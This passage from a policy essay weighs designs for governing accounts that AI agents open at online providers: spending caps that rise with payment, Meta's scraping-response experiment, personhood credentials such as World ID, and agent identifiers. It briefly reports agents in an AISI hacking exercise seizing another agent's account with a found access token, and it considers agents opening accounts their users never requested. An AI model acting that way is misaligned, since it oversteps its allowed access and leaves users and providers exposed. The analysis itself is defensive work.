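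The rule doesn't settle what happens when an agent opens an account on its own. If the agent invents a person, the account is as hard to trace as a concealed one. If it uses its user's details, the account is traced to someone who never asked for it. Making that user pay is defensible, since they chose to run the agent and can supervise it better than a host can, but they may not have been careless. A provider could ask the named person to accept or reject the account through a channel the agent can't use, such as an approval in a banking app.

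Someone may also forget an agent that is still running. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that when an agent outlives the session in which a user authorised it, organisations need to decide whether its credentials expire, transfer or require fresh authorisation. A provider could ask the responsible person to renew every year and suspend the account if nobody answers. Some honest customers would miss the message, as some owners of Danish domain names may have done.

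### Limits that rise with history

A provider can also accept an applicant it is unsure about and limit the damage with a small quota, payment in advance and a spending cap that rises as the customer pays. How fast the cap can safely rise depends on how much the computing is worth to an abuser.

Suppose the cap starts at $100 a month and the provider multiplies it by r after each paid month. An abuser who has used a full month's allowance owes a bill of B. Paying it raises the next month's cap to rB, which the abuser can use up and leave unpaid. If each dollar of computing is worth v dollars to the abuser, paying the bill is worthwhile only if

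v × r > 1.

A thief who resells access at a tenth of its value would need the cap to grow more than tenfold each month to profit from paying the bill. If a $100 cap doubles, paying the $100 bill brings in only $20 more, so the thief does best to leave after the first month with $10. Parks, who made up to 29 cents for each dollar of computing he took, would have needed his cap to grow to about three and a half times its size each month. Instead, he persuaded his providers to raise his limits.

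The calculation assumes that the abuser pays with real money. The owner of a stolen card can reverse a charge for about 120 days, so a cautious provider would count only older payments, which would also slow down honest customers. Even if every payment counted at once, a company that needed $10,000 of computing a month would wait until its eighth month under a cap that doubled, so it would need a faster route, such as showing documents.

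These limits work the same way for all three kinds of account because they depend on payment, not on who filled in the form. An agent that earns money and pays its bills will move up to higher limits like any other customer.

### Choosing a response by its predicted effect

A provider also has to decide which accounts to check again and which check to use. Most services apply fixed rules. In *Predictive Response Optimization*, Wilson, Goh and colleagues (2025) tested an alternative at Meta against accounts that used software to collect other users' information in bulk from Instagram and Facebook.

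For each suspicious account, their system considers every available response, including a CAPTCHA, a text-message code, a forced new login, a temporary ban and doing nothing. It predicts how much scraping would follow each one and how much it would put off users, measured by the days an account stays active and the bug reports it files. It then chooses the response with the highest score:

score = scraping prevented − w × harm to users.

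The weight w is the amount of scraping Meta would tolerate to avoid one unit of harm. Suppose a ban would prevent 100 units of scraping and take away three days of use, while a CAPTCHA would prevent 60 units and take away half a day. If w is 10, the ban scores higher, 70 to 55. If w is 20, the CAPTCHA scores higher, 50 to 40. The system retrains every day on the results of its earlier choices and keeps some randomness in its new ones, so it continues to try responses that once did badly.

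In autumn 2023, the researchers took accounts that Meta's software had flagged as automated and randomly assigned each to the existing fixed rules or the new system. The table shows averages per account over 14 days, with scraping requests weighted by how much personal information each returned.

| | Instagram | Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts in each group | about 546,000 | about 495,000 |
| Scraping under fixed rules | 16,700 | 3,540 |
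| Scraping under the new system | 6,830 | 3,380 |
| Change in scraping | −59% | −4.5% |
| Change in days active | +1.4% | −0.4%, within chance |

The two sites differ so much partly because Instagram's fixed rules either banned an account or did nothing. Facebook's rules already looked at other signs, such as how recently the account had registered, and sent less suspicious accounts through a recovery process instead of banning them. A provider that already has sensible rules should therefore expect a gain closer to Facebook's.

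The evidence on honest users is weaker than it looks because Meta had set its software so that about 90% of flagged accounts were automated. The averages for days active therefore mostly describe abusers, and harm to the honest 10% could easily go unnoticed.

In another experiment, with about 1.28 million accounts in each group, the researchers added the cost of text messages to the score. Spending on messages fell by 80%, with no significant change in scraping. The system had switched to other responses wherever they worked about as well, so most of the texted codes had been adding little protection.

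Abusers also adapted. In its first test, a new warning that users had to acknowledge cut scraping by 15%, and the system chose it 13% of the time. A month later, some abusers had learned to get past the warning and resumed scraping almost immediately, so the system chose it 4% of the time, whereas a fixed rule would have kept showing it.

Meta employees ran the study, and it covers only existing accounts at that company. Scraping is visible within days, but a cloud provider may wait months for a chargeback. A small host also won't have the 8 million accounts that Meta used to train each model. The method has an advantage for accounts that agents open, because it learns from what an account does and nobody has to work out who asked the agent to open it.

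### Proof of being one person

Limits on each account do little if one person can open thousands. With a limit of $100 per account, Stripe's user with 86,000 accounts could have taken $8.6 million of computing. A personhood credential would let a provider set the limit per person.

An issuer enrols each person at most once, and holders can then show websites that they have a credential without giving their names. Each website receives a different pseudonym for the holder, which stays the same on every visit. A website can therefore recognise a banned holder who comes back, but two websites can't compare their users, and the issuer can't see where anyone uses the credential.

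Adler and colleagues rely on two things that AI systems can't do: appear in person and forge strong cryptography. Issuers don't have to use biometrics. A government could give a credential to everyone with a tax number, and British Columbia already issues something similar. They prefer several issuers so that none has too much power, but this means one person could hold several credentials. With five issuers and one account per credential, Stripe's user would have needed the credentials of 17,200 people.

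Those people might be willing to sell. Adler and colleagues warn of "authentication farms", where people pass the personhood check and hand over the account, and recommend that credentials expire or that holders regularly verify themselves again. The experience of World, formerly Worldcoin, suggests that the risk is real. World scans people's irises with a device called the Orb and has rewarded them with its own cryptocurrency. Its co-founder Sam Altman also runs OpenAI, where two of the personhood paper's lead authors worked, though the paper says it doesn't endorse World's system.

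In 2023, Biometric Update's *Worldcoin may have a biometric data black market problem* described reports that fraudsters were buying iris scans to register accounts. The Conversation's *Worldcoin is scanning eyeballs to build a global ID and finance system* reports allegations that speculators persuaded people in Cambodia and Kenya to sign up and sell their World IDs. According to Biometric Update's *Thailand shuts down World iris scanning operation, orders deletion of biometrics*, a Thai data protection official said investigators had found a scheme that hired people to scan their irises for others' benefit. None of these articles shows what share of credentials was transferred to someone else.

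World has tried several uses for the credential. In Guatemala, it reserved some tickets to the singer Ricardo Arjona's November 2025 concerts for World ID holders to keep out resellers, according to Biometric Update's *World ID keeps concert tickets from scalpers and bots as Credentials expand*. By April 2026, 18 million people had scanned their irises and used their credentials 150 million times, an average of about eight times each, according to company figures in Biometric Update's *World ID makes case for enterprise scale authentication*. Those totals don't show how many holders still control their own credentials.

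Two trials involve AI agents. In March 2026, World released a test version of AgentKit, which lets a verified person delegate their World ID to an AI agent and works with the x402 payment system, according to Biometric Update's *AI agents inspire Skynet comparisons with fresh skins, more responsibility*. A website could then accept payment from an agent's wallet and confirm that one real person is behind it. In October, World launched tools for banks that combine liveness checks, credentials and agent verification, according to Singal (2026) in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*.

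An agent can't enrol for a credential by itself, but an agent whose user has delegated a credential to it could open accounts the user never asked for. The website would learn that a person had backed the agent, but not the person's name or whether they had approved the account. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that somebody harmed by an agent can sue only an identifiable person, and the credential alone doesn't identify one.

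### Privacy objections

Regulators have mostly objected to how World collects biometric data. In October 2025, when nearly two million people in Colombia had registered, the country ordered World to close permanently and delete its data. The regulator concluded that the financial reward had influenced people's consent and that they lacked clear information about how World would use their data, according to Biometric Update's *Colombia orders World shut-down, citing biometrics compliance failures*. World replied that it doesn't store biometric data, that it confirms consent several times, and that the reward is optional. Thailand ordered World to delete data from 1.2 million people.

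Spain stopped World's iris scanning in 2024, after about 400,000 people had taken part, some in exchange for about €80 in cryptocurrency. Complaints included that World collected children's data and offered no way to withdraw consent. Bavaria's regulator later ordered World to delete the iris codes it had stored without adequate security. When World returned to Spain in February 2026, the Spanish regulator warned it to justify why it needed biometric data at all, and World postponed its relaunch within days, according to El País' *World paraliza de nuevo su actividad de escaneado de iris en España* (2026). The newspaper notes that an iris doesn't change, so a person whose iris code leaks can't replace it like a password.

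A passport-based credential would avoid most of these complaints but still carry risks. Adler and colleagues warn that hostile governments could deny credentials to dissidents, that people may speak less freely if they doubt that they are anonymous, and that a website could lock out an honest user who broke a rule by accident.

Defences against lending credentials also conflict with privacy. Ide and Sharma (2025), in *Personhood Credentials: Human-Centered Design Recommendation*, interviewed 23 people, many of whom distrusted these credentials because the risks were unfamiliar. But participants suggested periodic biometric checks and expiring credentials, so that only the right person could use them. Each repeated check makes lending harder but gives the issuer another chance to collect the data that regulators want it to avoid.

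### Identifiers for agents

Another kind of credential belongs to the agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that each agent carry a unique identifier, with credentials that list what it may do, expire after a set time and can't be transferred to another agent. Developers would build systems that issue the credentials and let each agent prove who authorised it. Organisations that deploy agents would manage the credentials and recheck them whenever the underlying model changed.

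*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) favors identifiers that software generates cryptographically without a central issuer. Each identifier is unique, but an agent could generate a new one after a ban, so they help a provider only if someone accountable has vouched for them. A version number isn't enough either, because every agent from the same release shares it.

An agent's identifier is easy to lend because it depends on a secret key that anyone with access to the agent's files may be able to copy. In AISI's hacking exercise, agents took over another agent's account with an access token they found online. Short expiry times and storing the key in hardware that prevents copying both limit the damage.

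Identifiers mainly help delegated agents, whose users want websites to recognise them. A fraudster's agent can leave its identifier out and fill in the form as a person would. A self-opened account may carry the identifier of whoever deployed the agent, which would help investigators, but an agent running its own copy of a free model may have none. In November 2025 the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that identifier schemes were at an early stage and judged it too soon to tell whether they would work at scale.

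### Comparing and combining the designs

The table sets these designs beside the rule that providers must refuse self-opened accounts.

| Design | What the provider must verify | Accounts affected | Main way it fails | Burden on honest users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rule | that a person asked for the account | self-opened, and often delegated by mistake | the form doesn't show who asked | proof of identity for everyone, and refusal of many agents |
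| Responsible person | who answers for the account | all three | false and borrowed identities | an identity check, with some false refusals |
| Rising limits and selective response | payment history and behaviour | all three | one abuser opens many small accounts | slower growth for new customers, and occasional extra checks |
| Personhood credential | that the applicant holds a valid credential and hasn't reached the limit | mainly concealed accounts opened in bulk | people lend or sell credentials | enrolment, sometimes with biometrics, and exclusion of people without a credential |
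| Agent identifier | which agent is applying and who vouches for it | mainly delegated | other agents don't show one | setup for people who use agents |

Combining the designs can also offset their weaknesses. For example, a provider could let anyone open a small account and ask for a responsible person only when a customer wants a higher limit. Suppose 2% of the hypothetical service's 980,000 honest applicants eventually ask for one. At the best vendor's 10.5% false refusal rate, the identity check would wrongly refuse about 2,100 people instead of 103,000, and those people would keep their small accounts.

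The starting limit then determines which agents the rule affects. An agent that runs its own large model on rented chips would soon exceed $100 and have to name someone responsible for it. An agent that needs only a small server, and sends its requests to a model elsewhere, could stay below the limit indefinitely and never have to name anyone.
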